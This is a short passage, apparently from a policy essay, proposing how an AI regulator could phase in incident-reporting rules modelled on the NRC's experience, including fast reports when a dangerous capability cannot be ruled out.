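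The NRC rewrote its first list of reportable events after three years of experience with it. An AI regulator could start by requiring urgent reports of breaches and quarterly reports on everything else, then use a year of quarterly figures to set a numerical threshold for gains that must be reported within days. The objection is that a year is a long time at the current pace, but the regulator could also require companies from the start to report within a day when they can't rule out a dangerous capability, since that duty needs no baseline.
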